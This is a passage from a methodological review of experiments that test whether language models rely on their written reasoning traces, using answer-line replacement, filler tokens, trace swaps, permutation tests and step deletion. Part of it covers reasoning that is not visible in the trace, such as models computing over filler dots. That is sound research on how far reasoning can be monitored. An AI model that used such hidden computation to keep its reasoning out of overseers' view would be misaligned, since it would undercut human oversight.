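The rows aren't strictly comparable, because some models saw a more forceful version of the wrong line. The 100% for Qwen 2.5-7B comes from that version and from scoring that ignores minus signs. Strict scoring gives 30%, though the model gets no answers right under either rule. With the milder version, the Qwen 2.5 models followed the wrong line 59% of the time at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. The largest model could solve 30 of the 100 problems without a trace. It followed the wrong line on one of the 70 it couldn't solve that way, so it was evidently getting its answers from the steps.

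Model size only partly explains how often a model follows the wrong line. With the milder version, Phi-4-14B followed it five times as often as Qwen 2.5-14B. With the forceful version, Qwen 2.5-14B followed it 17.5% of the time and the newer Qwen3-14B 48%. The contradiction may also have caused Phi-4 to make other errors, because 31% of its answers matched neither the steps nor the wrong line, whereas only 15% were wrong when the line was correct.

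Garcia also varied the steps and the answer line independently. Qwen 2.5-3B had these accuracies:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong steps | 95% | 2% |

The answer line moves accuracy by 60 to 93 points, which supports Garcia's conclusion that it is the main influence, but the steps matter more than that conclusion suggests. Correct steps add 38 points when the answer line is wrong, but only 5 when it is correct, because accuracy is then already close to 100%. For Qwen3-8B, the gains are 31 points and 1 point. An experiment that corrupts the steps but leaves a correct answer line in place will therefore detect only a small part of the model's dependence on the steps.

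### Separating the steps from the final number

Liu took problems that small models had solved, changed particular numbers in the traces, and had each model state its answer immediately after the altered trace. For Qwen2.5-1.5B the results were:

| Trace | Intermediate numbers | Final answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Right | Right | 100% |
| All numbers corrupted | Wrong | Wrong | 7.9% |
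| All numbers except the answer corrupted | Wrong | Right | 100% |
| Answer replaced | Right | Wrong | 7.6% |
| Cut off before the answer first appears | Right | Absent | 39.9% |
| No trace | Absent | Absent | 10.6% |

Restoring the correct answer to a trace full of wrong numbers raises accuracy by 92 points, so the model can answer correctly using that number alone. But the comparison is with a trace that contains a wrong answer, not one with the answer missing, so part of the gain may come from removing the wrong answer.

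Accuracy is already 100% when only the written answer is correct, so correcting the intermediate numbers too can't raise it. Liu therefore repeated the comparison with a version of the model without instruction tuning, which scored 73.5% when only the answer was correct. Correcting the intermediate numbers too added 2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 6.

When a wrong number replaces the answer in the trace, the correct steps before it don't help this model. Its accuracy is no higher than when every number is corrupted, and it gives the planted number 92% of the time. Yet the model can use the steps when the trace stops before the answer. Accuracy is then 29 points higher than with no trace and 32 points higher than with the wrong answer in place. Adding a neutral closing sentence after the cut left accuracy at 46.1%, so the unfinished ending doesn't explain the difference. Liu concludes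 that copying takes precedence over a calculation the model could otherwise complete.

That calculation is usually short. The cut traces kept 79% of their length on average, and in 77% of the problems a single operation on two numbers in the last remaining sentence gives the answer. The model solved 45% of these problems and 23% of the others. The two other models gained less from the cut traces. Llama-3.2-1B rose from 1.9% with no trace to 18.3% with a cut trace, and Gemma-2-2B rose from 1.4% to 5.8%.

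Copying also explains why Liu could shuffle the other steps with almost no drop in score as long as the step with the answer stayed last. Qwen scored 61% when that step came first, 69% when it came three quarters of the way through, and 99% when it came last. A gradual preference for recent text would have produced a smoother rise.

The model doesn't always copy the last number in the trace, though. Liu added a wrong number after the correct trace, leaving the right answer where it was. Qwen copied the wrong number 89% of the time when it was written as "the answer is X", 77% with "the answer should be X", 45% when the number stood alone, and 21% with "Note: X". The model's answer seems to depend on text near the end that reads like a conclusion.

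Liu also reports that when the models write freely, their answer matches the last number in their own trace 96% to 97% of the time, and at least 90% of the time when the answer is wrong. Liu takes the second figure as a sign of copying, but it is weak evidence, because a model that had calculated a wrong result step by step would also end its trace with that result.

### Results that point the other way

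In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) deleted every sentence in the traces that stated the answer, which removed between 3% and 11% of the words. Accuracy did not detectably change on the exam questions of MMLU-Pro and MedQA, and it fell by about half a point on the logic questions of LogiQA. They show these results for one of their eight pairings of a model that writes the trace and a model that reads it.

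This is compatible with Garcia's and Liu's findings, because deleting an answer and replacing it test different things. A model may answer correctly when the answer line is deleted and still follow a wrong answer put in its place. Qwen 2.5-3B did both in Garcia's main experiment, where it scored 96% without the line.

Multiple-choice questions also make it hard to delete the answer completely. If a calculation ends in 0.4 and one of the options is 0.4, the trace still identifies that option after the sentence "the answer is C" is deleted. Wang and Wei partly addressed this by removing words that the trace shared with the correct option, which lowered accuracy only slightly. Inserting words from a wrong option lowered it more, but the model chose that option only 6% to 8% of the time. As they cut more from the end of each trace, accuracy declined smoothly, with no sudden drop where the conclusion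 had been. The useful information on these tasks seems to be spread through the trace.

Chen and colleagues tested a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on the AIME 2025 competition problems. Masking every occurrence of the correct answer in the trace lowered the model's accuracy from 91.3% to 73.3%. The model scored 4% with no trace, so about four fifths of the trace's benefit survived the masking. Some of that remaining benefit may again come from the model redoing the last step of arithmetic. In one trace, the model finds 21 and 49 and adds them to get 70. Masking the 70 still leaves "21+49 =" in the trace.

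Chen and colleagues then inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." into the traces, up to three times as often as the true answer appeared. Accuracy stayed at 91.3%. They correctly conclude that the model doesn't just pick the most frequent answer, but the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of copying. The true answers all remained in the trace, and the false one was the same for every problem and unrelated to the calculation. They also don't specify where they put the false sentences, so perhaps few of them came last.

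The line-shuffled traces provide better evidence against simple copying. If the shuffle also moved the false sentences, a false answer would have been the last one mentioned in about three quarters of the traces at the highest dose. Accuracy fell only from 90.9% to 86.3%, far less than it would have if the model had copied the last answer it read.

### What accounts for the difference

Whether a model follows a wrong answer in the trace depends heavily on whether the correct answer is still there. When Garcia replaced the right line with a wrong one, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it 59% of the time, even in the milder version. When Liu added a wrong answer and left the right one in the trace, the same model copied the wrong answer 9.5% of the time. The smaller Qwen and Llama models copied an added wrong answer 87% to 95% of the time. Larger models therefore appear better at rejecting a wrong answer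 when the right one is also available.

The wrong answer's position also affects how often the model follows it. When Garcia moved it from the end of the trace to a heading above the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it 2% of the time, down from 59%.

Models also copy wrong answers from the trace in tasks other than arithmetic. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* gave models source passages and a trace in which the correct answer had been replaced with the title of an irrelevant passage. Across four sizes of Qwen3, between 39.9% and 63.6% of previously correct answers became wrong, and in 27.5% to 41.8% of the edited cases the model gave the inserted title. The second range is the better measure of copying because the first also includes answers that the edit disrupted without the model copying the title, and answers that would have changed on a rerun. Garcia obtained similar results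 on commonsense questions with answers in words, where Qwen 2.5-3B followed the wrong conclusion 76% of the time and Qwen 2.5-7B did so 66% of the time.

The large differences between models of the same size remain unexplained. Instruction tuning isn't the cause of copying, because Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong line more often before tuning (90%) than after (59%). Training on another model's reasoning traces doesn't seem to prevent copying, since a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1 followed the wrong line 98% of the time.

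The effect of a trace's length is also unclear. The final answer usually appears once in a GSM8K solution, but it appears seven times in the AIME trace that ends in 70. None of these experiments gave a model as large as GPT-OSS-120B a long mathematical trace with every correct answer replaced by a plausible wrong one, so the robustness that Chen and colleagues found could come from the model's size or from the correct answers they left in place.

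### Surrogates that control for the written answer

Testing whether a model uses its steps requires surrogates that control what information the trace contains about the answer. There are three basic kinds.

| Surrogate | What it keeps | What it destroys | What a change in the model's answers shows | What stays confounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer removed | The steps and their order | Every statement of the answer | The model was using the written answer | Effects of the gap or its filler |
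| Answer replaced | The steps, the format and the answer's position | Agreement between the steps and the stated answer | The model uses the written answer, if it gives the planted one | Disruption from the contradiction |
| Answer position fixed | The answer line, word for word and in place | The content or order of the other steps | The model uses something besides the answer line | Damage to fluency or format in the steps |

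Removing an answer from a trace requires finding it first. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) locates the earliest point at which a trace states the complete correct answer. For AIME, it searches for the answer as a standalone number, and for other tasks a second model reads the trace and marks the place. The number search can mark a point too early, for example when a trace mentions a speed of 70 km/h long before it reaches the answer 70. In grid-based logic puzzles, a trace may fill in most of the cells before it states the whole solution, so the method also records when the trace first states each cell's value.

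Even after the written answer is completely removed from the trace, a correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the steps, because it may have solved the problem from the question. Traces that lead to a wrong answer avoid this difficulty. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) takes flawed reasoning that explains a student's error, masks the final answer and asks a model to continue. If the model arrives at the student's wrong answer, it has probably followed the steps, since solving the problem correctly would have produced a different answer. However, the paper instructs the model to follow the student's logic and not to correct it, so it tests whether the steps lead to the answer. A researcher would have to leave out that instruction to learn whether a model would normally rely on the steps.

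When replacing the answer in a trace, the researcher should change every occurrence and choose a plausible replacement. They should then count separately how often the model gives the replacement, the original answer, or something else. A flip rate would combine the replacement answers with the other changed answers, although only the replacement answers are evidence of copying.

Keeping the answer in the same position is the right control when shuffling the steps, but a correct answer line can hide the steps' influence, as it did in Garcia's experiment. A more sensitive design compares intact and altered steps twice, once with no answer line and once with the same wrong answer line at the end of both versions. With the wrong answer line, Garcia's three-billion-parameter model got 40% right from correct steps and 2% from corrupted ones. Copying the answer line can't explain that difference,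 because the line was the same in both versions.

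## Missing traces, filler text and traces from other questions

The surrogates described so far are altered versions of the model's own trace. A researcher can also remove the trace or replace it with a different text. The table lists six ways to do this, starting with the one that preserves least.

| Replacement | What it keeps | Null hypothesis | What stays confounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | The question | The model answers the same way without a trace | Length, format and everything the trace says |
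| Filler symbols | Length | Any text of this length has the same effect | Hidden calculation over the filler, and reactions to odd input |
| Random words | Length and typical vocabulary | Any words typical of traces have the same effect | Topic, fluency and meaning |
| Encyclopedia text | Length, fluency and topic | Any text on the topic has the same effect | The facts needed, the reasoning and the stated answer |
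| Trace from another question | Fluency, the form of an argument and usually a stated answer | Any trace in the set has the same effect | Mismatched topic, and copying of the other answer |
| Trace from a near-identical question | Almost everything except the details that change the answer | Those details make no difference | Following the steps or copying the stated answer, and prior knowledge |

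### Questions the model can answer without a trace

A model's robustness to a corrupted trace is uninformative if it can answer from the question alone. Garcia calls this the question-solvability confound, and defines it as present when

accuracy with the trace − accuracy with the question only ≤ ε,

where ε is a small threshold. On Garcia's rule, a researcher must first show that the gap exceeds a chosen minimum, using a statistical test that rejects equal accuracy. Only then does it make sense to test whether corrupting a particular part of the trace lowers accuracy.

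Garcia applied the rule to the 60 problems whose traces define the key quantities at the start. Phi-3-mini passed, solving 80% with the trace and 23% without it. Qwen 2.5-3B solved 18% with the trace and 8% without it, a gap that could be chance (p = 0.18). Corrupting the first third of the trace cut Qwen's accuracy from 18% to 2% (p = 0.006). Garcia treats that result as descriptive only, which seems too strict. A model that scores 90% with or without a trace, but 40% with a corrupted one, is clearly using the trace. The question-only control is essential when corruption has no effect, but less important when the effect is large.

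The average gap can also hide differences between questions. If a model can solve half of the questions without a trace, corrupting the trace may affect only the other half. A researcher can restrict the test to questions that the model usually gets wrong without a trace. The no-trace accuracy on these questions should then be measured again in new runs, because the model will have missed some of them by chance.

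Older benchmarks may no longer leave much room for a reasoning trace to improve accuracy. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) found that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80% to 90% of the problems in several older competition sets with no written reasoning. Its success was unrelated to the problems' difficulty, which Greenblatt takes as strong evidence that the model had seen them in training.

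### Free and forced answers

A model given no trace may write its own. DeepSeek-V3.1 did this when Chen and colleagues let it write freely, and it solved 46.33% of the AIME 2025 problems, compared with 0% when they forced it to answer immediately.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last three columns use forced answers.

| Benchmark and model | No trace, free | No trace, forced | Random tokens | Random words | Original trace |
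|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, OLMo-3.1-32B | 28.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 78.0 |
| AIME, GPT-OSS-120B | 7.0 | 4.0 | 12.5 | 3.3 | 91.3 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 88.7 |
| CodeElo, OLMo-3.1-32B | 49.0 | 7.6 | 10.8 | 14.8 | 55.9 |
| CodeElo, GPT-OSS-120B | 23.2 | 21.8 | 13.7 | 21.3 | 50.3 |
| CodeElo, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 17.9 | 20.6 | 63.5 |
| GPQA, OLMo-3.1-32B | 32.3 | 35.9 | 28.3 | 22.2 | 58.1 |
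| GPQA, GPT-OSS-120B | 48.5 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 38.9 | 71.2 |
| GPQA, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67.2 | 47.0 | 49.5 | 47.5 | 78.8 |

With the original trace in place, scores in the two formats differ by at most 1.2 points. They diverge when the trace is missing, so the choice of format can strongly affect how useful the trace appears. On CodeElo's programming problems, the trace raises OLMo's score by 6 points in the free format and 48 points in the forced format. The free format compares the stored trace with whatever the model would write in its place, while the forced format compares it with an immediate answer, which is the right comparison for a test of readout.

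Chen and colleagues say that forced answering ensures all the measured accuracy comes from the trace. That holds fairly well on AIME, but not on GPQA, where the models scored 36% to 47% with forced answers and no trace, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options.

A prompt must still represent a missing trace in some way. Li and colleagues tested two ways on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage. Qwen3-4B scored 48.0% with its own trace, 41.8% with a short note saying that the reasoning was masked, and 37.9% with an empty field. The trace therefore adds about 6 or 10 points, depending on the baseline. For Qwen3-14B, the note and the empty field gave nearly the same score. When Gemma4-E4B was given an empty thinking section, it reasoned again before answering, so researchers should check the output to confirm that a forced answer was immediate.

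### Filler text as a control for extra computation

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so a long trace lets it do more calculation before it answers, whatever the trace's content. Replacing the trace with filler text, such as Lanham and colleagues' rows of dots, tests whether this extra calculation explains the benefit. The filler should match the trace's length in tokens, since one symbol may take up more than one token.

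In early tests, filler dots did not raise accuracy, which suggested that filler was a harmless control. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that filler could match written reasoning on certain tasks, but only in models trained specifically to use it. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when answering directly. Pfau and colleagues warned against assuming that the same would be true of larger models.

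Many later models do benefit from filler. Greenblatt forced Claude Opus 4.5 to answer 907 fairly easy competition problems immediately. It solved 45% with no filler and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the problem. Dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well. With written reasoning the model solved 91%, so the gain from filler was about 13% as large as the gain from reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested counting filler on thirteen models. On four-digit multiplication, Claude Opus 4.5 gained 10 points, while GLM-5 showed no reliable change.

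In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) looked at what happens inside the model. They asked DeepSeek V3 to recall a number, such as the age at which Mozart died, and add another number to it. Filler raised its accuracy from 54% to about 72%. On their tasks, filler helped only when it came after the question, where the model can use the question while processing the filler.

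They then took the model's stored internal state at the filler positions for one question and inserted it into a run on another question, which had the same number to add but different facts to recall. The first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The model had stored different information at the filler positions for each question, even though the dots were identical.

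If the answer stays the same when filler dots replace the trace, the model may still have used the trace when it had one and done the calculation while processing the dots when it didn't. A small effect from replacing the trace with filler is therefore not good evidence that the model ignores its trace.

Filler can also affect a model by means other than extra calculation. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them. Qwen3-235B still benefited from the filler in multiplication without worked examples, although nothing it calculated at those positions could have depended on the question. The researchers suggest that the filler may change how the model distributes its attention or treats positions in the text.

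Some filler sharply lowers accuracy. Using counting numbers as filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on Greenblatt's generated arithmetic problems from 53% to 32%, although repeating the problem ten times raised it to 68%. Qwen3.5-397B scored 91% on multiplication without filler but close to zero when the filler was a list of animals or fruits, because it abandoned the short answer format and wrote long outputs. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points from filler on multiple-choice questions, but more than 64 padding tokens, special symbols normally used to fill out short inputs, severely hurt the performance of most of the models.

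A trace could easily beat filler that harms the model's performance. A researcher should therefore test several kinds of filler and compare the trace with the best one before attributing the trace's benefit to its content.

### Random words and encyclopedia text

Random words are closer to a real trace than dots are. Chen and colleagues tried replacing each token with one drawn uniformly from the model's vocabulary, and replacing each word with one drawn according to how often words occur in the traces. Accuracy on AIME was 0% to 3% with random words, compared with 62% to 90% with the trace's own words in shuffled order. They conclude that it matters which words the trace contains.

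They don't make clear whether the random words came from the same trace or from all the traces together. If they came from the same trace, a number that occurs seven times in it would appear at least once in 99.9% of the random versions, and the result would be much like an ordinary shuffle. The very large difference in accuracy suggests that they pooled the traces. If so, the comparison shows that the model needs words from the particular trace and that general mathematical vocabulary isn't enough.

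Random text can itself change a model's accuracy. On CodeElo, it raised DeepSeek from 0% with no trace to about 20%, although it contained no solution to the problem. The original trace therefore adds 63 points compared with no trace, but only 43 compared with random words. On GPQA, random words lowered OLMo from 36% to 22%, so the measured gain from its original trace is 36 points instead of 22. An empty trace may disrupt one model while random text disrupts another, so it helps to report both baselines.

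Encyclopedia text can serve as coherent filler. Wang and Wei used a keyword search to find Wikipedia passages that matched each trace in topic and approximate length, and gave them to the model in place of the trace. The gain over no trace was close to zero. By contrast, in the pairing of models they use as their main example, a trace with all its words shuffled raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro by about 20 points.

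This is good evidence against the idea that any relevant text would help, but it doesn't show that the model needs reasoning, because a passage on the right topic may lack the facts that the question requires. Li and colleagues tested a replacement that had those facts. They took the sentences that HotpotQA's creators had marked as necessary and cut them to the length of the trace. Qwen3-4B scored 47.5% with these sentences and 48.0% with its trace. On MuSiQue, a harder dataset of the same kind, the sentences beat the trace by 2.7 points. A list of facts can therefore replace the trace on these questions, although choosing the right facts is much of the work of answering them, and the researchers had done that for the model.

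### Swapping traces among questions

A trace written for another question is real reasoning, with normal grammar, a sequence of steps and usually a stated answer. Swapping traces corresponds to misalignment in the speech study, which compared brain activity with a different part of the same story.

If every trace goes to exactly one question, the swap is a true permutation. It keeps the whole set of questions and the whole set of traces, and changes only the pairing. Suppose a model answers four questions with each of four traces, in 16 separate runs, with these results:

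| Question | Train trace | Eggs trace | Discount trace | Coins trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Eggs | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Discount | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Coins | Right | Right | Right | Right |

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair the questions with the traces. The original pairing gives four right answers. Among the other 23, three pairings give three right answers, nine give two and eleven give one. No other pairing does as well as the original, so p = 1/24, or 0.042. The calculation doesn't need an added 1, because the 24 already include the original pairing.

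The null hypothesis is that the model's answer to each question has the same distribution whichever of the four traces it reads. The four answers to each question are then exchangeable, so the test is exact. Because the 24 pairings reuse the same 16 answers, the researcher must include the pairings that leave some traces with their own questions. Dropping them would break the group structure that the permutation test relies on. A researcher who runs the model again for every pairing can leave them out.

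The coins question contributes nothing, because the model solves it with any trace. If the discount question were equally easy, two pairings would give four right answers and p would rise to 0.083. If all four questions were easy, p would be 1. Questions that the model can solve unaided weaken the test, but they don't cause false positives.

### Mismatched topics and matched groups

Rejecting this null hypothesis may show only that the model needs a trace on the right topic. A trace about eggs doesn't help with a question about trains, and it may confuse the model. Suppose there are six questions: two about journeys, two about eggs and two about discounts. The model answers correctly with either trace on the right topic, perhaps because both contain the method it needs, and fails with any other trace. Of the 720 possible pairings of traces with questions, only the 8 that keep every trace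 within its topic give six right answers. So p = 8/720, or 0.011, although the model does no better with a question's own trace than with the other one on the same topic.

Swapping traces only within matched groups solves this problem. In this example, swapping within topics leaves only the 8 pairings that give six right answers, so p is 1. The test correctly gives no evidence that the model uses anything more specific than the topic. However, matching reduces the number of possible pairings, which limits how small p can be. Four matched pairs allow only 16 pairings, so p can't fall below 0.0625. With five pairs, there are 32 pairings and the minimum is 0.031.

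Li and colleagues show how much an unmatched trace can mislead a model. They gave two Qwen3 models traces from other HotpotQA questions, matched for length but not topic, and excluded traces that contained the correct answer. The prompt still included all the passages needed to answer the question. The four-billion-parameter model scored 7.2% with these traces, compared with 41.8% when it had only the note about masked reasoning. The larger model scored 8.7%, compared with 43.7%.

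The smaller model scores 41 points higher with its own trace than with the swapped trace, and 6 points higher than with the note. Most of the 41-point difference therefore comes from the harm that the wrong trace does, probably because the models repeated the answer stated in it. It would be useful to count how often they did so.

Swapping traces only between questions with the same correct answer would control for this copying. If two multiple-choice traces both conclude that the answer is C, a model that copies the conclusion will be right with either one, so any loss of accuracy after the swap must have another cause.

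### A near-identical question with a different answer

The closest match is a trace from a question that differs only in the detail that determines the answer. For the 180 km train journey, the trace could come from a version where the train travels at 90 km an hour instead of 60, so its answer is two hours instead of three. The topic, format and length stay almost the same, and the researcher knows which answer the swapped trace supports.

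To create conflicts between traces and source passages, Li and colleagues made a second version of the passages, replacing the correct answer throughout with another of the same type, such as a different person's name. They kept a pair of versions only if a second model could recover the intended answer from each, and tested all four combinations of passages and traces.

When the trace was put back as gpt-oss-20b's own thinking, the model answered 96.7% of the matching combinations correctly. When the traces were swapped, it gave the trace's answer 69.4% of the time. All but 6.6% of its answers matched exactly one of the two sources, so general disruption can't explain much of the change. This is much stronger evidence that the trace's content matters than a fall in accuracy after an unmatched swap would be.

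The swap still doesn't separate the effect of the steps from that of the stated answer, because the two traces differ in both. Much of the result could come from the model copying the stated answer. In related tests on the original questions, two Qwen3 models given only the last line of the trace scored within 2 points of their accuracy with the full trace. Removing the answer line from both traces before the swap would give a better test of the steps.

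The model's prior knowledge also affects the result. Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro the traces in a separate request with thinking switched off. It followed the swapped trace 54.4% of the time when the trace stated the original answer, but only 16.1% when the trace stated the invented one. Some edited passages may still have hinted at the original answer, which would have the same effect. Researchers should run the swap in both directions and report both results, because either figure alone would misrepresent how far the model relies on its trace.

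## Deleted steps compared with random deletions

Replacing a whole trace can show that a model uses it, but not which parts matter. To find out, researchers delete one step, usually a sentence, at a time. Step necessity is the share of these deletions that change the model's answer. Researchers also give the model each step alone, and step sufficiency is the share of steps that reproduce the original answer.

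In *The illusion of reasoning*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) ran both tests on commercial models for one or two dollars per model per task. An early version of the paper covers 13 models, and a later version covers 16. The six tasks include judging whether a review is positive or negative, solving school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, identifying news topics and answering medical exam questions. Most tasks have 400 to 500 questions.

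Deleting a step changed GPT-5.4's answer 0.1% of the time on sentiment and 8.8% on arithmetic. Claude Opus 4.6-R and DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed below 15% on both. For two smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, deleting a step changed 91.3% and 92.5% of arithmetic answers. In the later version, it changed between 74% and 88% of the answers from OpenAI's o4-mini on five of the six tasks.

Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "genuine" when the trace improves accuracy and single steps matter, "scaffolding" when it improves accuracy but single steps don't matter, and "decorative" when neither holds. They conclude that a model's training determines whether its reasoning is faithful.

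### No rerun baseline

For a trace of n steps, the protocol uses 2n + 3 test prompts: n with one step deleted, n with one step alone, and three with all the steps shuffled. None contains the full trace in its original order, so the study has no rerun baseline. The models ran at temperature 0, which makes them choose the most likely next token and reduces random variation. But the original answer came at the end of freely written reasoning, while the test answers came from a differently worded prompt, which could change an answer even if the deletion had no effect.

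The shuffled traces are the closest substitute for the missing baseline because they contain every step. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems on which each model's answer matched its original answer, calculated from the published rates.

| Model | All steps, shuffled | All steps but one | One step alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.5 | 91.2 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 97.6 | 95.2 | 88.7 |
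| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 93.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.2 | 71.6 | 70.5 |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 9.2 | 11.3 | 11.1 |

A model that uses its steps should reproduce its answer more often when it is given more of them. GPT-5.4 does, although Basu and Chakraborty call its reasoning decorative. Nemotron-Ultra, whose arithmetic reasoning they call genuine, reproduces about a tenth of its answers whether it is given one step or all of them. MiniMax's traces average nearly 12 steps, but its rate varies by less than 3 points however many it is given. The two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces also reproduce about as few answers with one step (5.7% and 6.7%) as with all but one (8.7% and 7.5%). These high necessity rates therefore seem to come mostly from something that all the test prompts share, which weakens the conclusion about training.

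Nemotron-Ultra's necessity of 88.7% is especially hard to interpret because the model gets only 43% of the arithmetic problems right. Suppose each test prompt amounted to a new attempt with the same accuracy, and wrong attempts never produced the same number twice. The answer would then change in 57% of cases if the model always solved the same problems, and in 82% if it had a 43% chance of solving each problem. An unreliable model can therefore score high on step necessity without depending on any particular step. The observed rate is higher than both figures, so the test prompts probably made the model less accurate.

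Some replies may not have contained an answer that the scoring program could read. Given a single step, o4-mini reproduced its original sentiment answer only 1.6% of the time, although the prompt still included the review and guessing would match about half the time. Kimi-K2.5 scored 3% on sentiment when asked to answer without a trace, and 0% with a stricter output format in the prompt. Guessing would score about 50%, yet Basu and Chakraborty conclude that Kimi can't answer correctly without reasoning. On invented reviews that each contained one clear keyword, MiniMax changed its answer after every deletion. It must have either contradicted the plain meaning of the review every time or failed to give a readable answer. Models that think before replying may have run out of tokens before they reached an answer.

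Basu and Chakraborty report a scoring error of this kind in their paper. For news topics, an early version of the program searched for the category "world" first and found it in 475 of Claude's 497 replies, which used phrases such as "real-world implications". After they corrected the program, Claude's accuracy rose from 27% to 86% and its step necessity fell from 73% to 3.5%.

Step necessity also depends on trace length. If every trace has exactly one crucial step, necessity is 25% for traces of four steps and 6% for traces of 17. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 17.1 steps on medical questions with a necessity of 4.0%, or roughly 0.7 necessary steps per trace. Claude averaged 2.8 steps on arithmetic with a necessity of 4.8%, or roughly 0.13 per trace. The share of traces with at least one necessary step would compare models more fairly.

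### Random selections of the same size

A rerun baseline shows whether deleting a step has any effect. It does not show whether a step matters more than the others. For that comparison, Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, propose random selections of the same size. They developed the method mainly for the words of a model's input. An explanation method first picks the 20% of words that seem most important, for example those to which the model pays most attention. ICE then keeps those words, removes the rest and calculates

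retention = [s(selected words) − s(empty input)] / [s(full input) − s(empty input)],

where s is the score the model gives its prediction. ICE repeats the calculation for 50 random selections with the same number of words. The win rate is the share of random selections that the chosen words beat, and the p-value follows the formula given earlier, (1 + b)/51, where b counts the random selections that do at least as well.

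In Basu and Chakraborty's example, a model scores "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" at 0.78 for positive sentiment, "gorgeous seductive" at 0.72 and an empty input at 0.50. Retention, the share of the full text's gain over the empty input that the two words preserve, is 0.22/0.28 = 0.79. If the two words beat 46 of the 50 random selections, the win rate is 92%, which the paper calls strong faithfulness, but the p-value is 5/51, or 0.098. For a single text to reach the 5% level, the selected words must win at least 49 of the 50 comparisons.

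An average over many texts is much more precise. If the selected words are no better than random ones, the win rate for each text is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. The average over 500 texts then has a standard error of about 1.3 points. ICE's threshold for calling an explanation faithful is an average of 60%, which is therefore well above chance.

### Raw scores and corrected scores for reasoning steps

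Basu and Chakraborty also compared raw and baseline-corrected scores on 120 step-level configurations, covering ten models, six tasks and two measures. The measures were sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which is how much the prediction worsens when the selected text is removed. They counted a raw score above 0.5 or a win rate above 55% as a positive verdict.

They report that the verdicts on comprehensiveness disagreed in 44% of cases. That figure appears to cover both measures, since the 53 disagreements are 44% of 120. In 49 of the 53, only the raw score gave a positive verdict. For example, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a raw score of 0.86 on sentiment but a win rate of 0.20.

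Basu and Chakraborty attribute this to damaged input. They argue that removing any text harms the prediction, so a high raw score is not evidence of faithfulness. That is plausible, but a chain in which every step is necessary would give the same result. If a calculation has six steps and the model needs all of them, deleting any one changes the answer, so deleting a selected step has no more effect than deleting a random one. The corrected score would then make a model that uses its whole trace look unfaithful. A researcher could separate the two explanations by deleting a sentence that should not matter, such as a repeated fact, from about the same place in the trace as the original deletion.

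Ties could also have lowered the win rates, because ICE counts a win only when the selected text scores strictly higher. Suppose the step test records only whether the answer changed, and that deleting the selected step and deleting a random one each change it 86% of the time, independently. The selected step then wins 0.86 × 0.14 = 12% of comparisons, although the steps are equally important. Counting each tie as half a win would bring the rate to 50%.

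The step version also doesn't say how to choose the steps it compares with random subsets of ⌊k × n⌋ steps, where the brackets mean rounding down. With k = 0.2, the formula selects no steps from a trace of fewer than five, and Claude's and GPT-5.4's arithmetic traces in *The illusion of reasoning* averaged 2.8 and 3.8 steps.

### Deletion and infilling

Even with random selections as a baseline, the result depends on how the researcher removes the rest of the text. ICE uses both deletion and infilling. Infilling replaces the removed words with words from other examples, which keeps the text the same length. A filter excludes replacement words that would give away the label.

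The largest difference between deletion and infilling occurred with Llama 3.2, a three-billion-parameter model, on e-SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The words with the most attention had a win rate of 86.4% under deletion and 42.6% under infilling, so changing only the method changed the verdict from faithful to worse than random. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the two rates were 77.3% and 77.5%. Switching methods moved the win rate across the 55% threshold in 5 of 28 comparisons. These experiments tested only input words, so they don't show how often the verdict would change for reasoning steps.

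Deletion is sometimes the stricter test. On long film reviews, Llama 3.2's win rate rose from 71.3% under deletion to 91.8% under infilling. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting four fifths of a long review badly damages the text. Random deletions do the same damage, though, so the baseline should remove any effect common to all selections. The remaining difference must depend on which words are left. With reasoning steps, infilling might mean replacing only a single sentence with one of similar length from another trace, which would keep the later steps in their original positions.

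Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both methods and treating any difference between their results as uncertainty about the explanation. Agreement between the results is reassuring but not conclusive, because both methods produce text the model would rarely see in ordinary use.

### What the random selections fail to match

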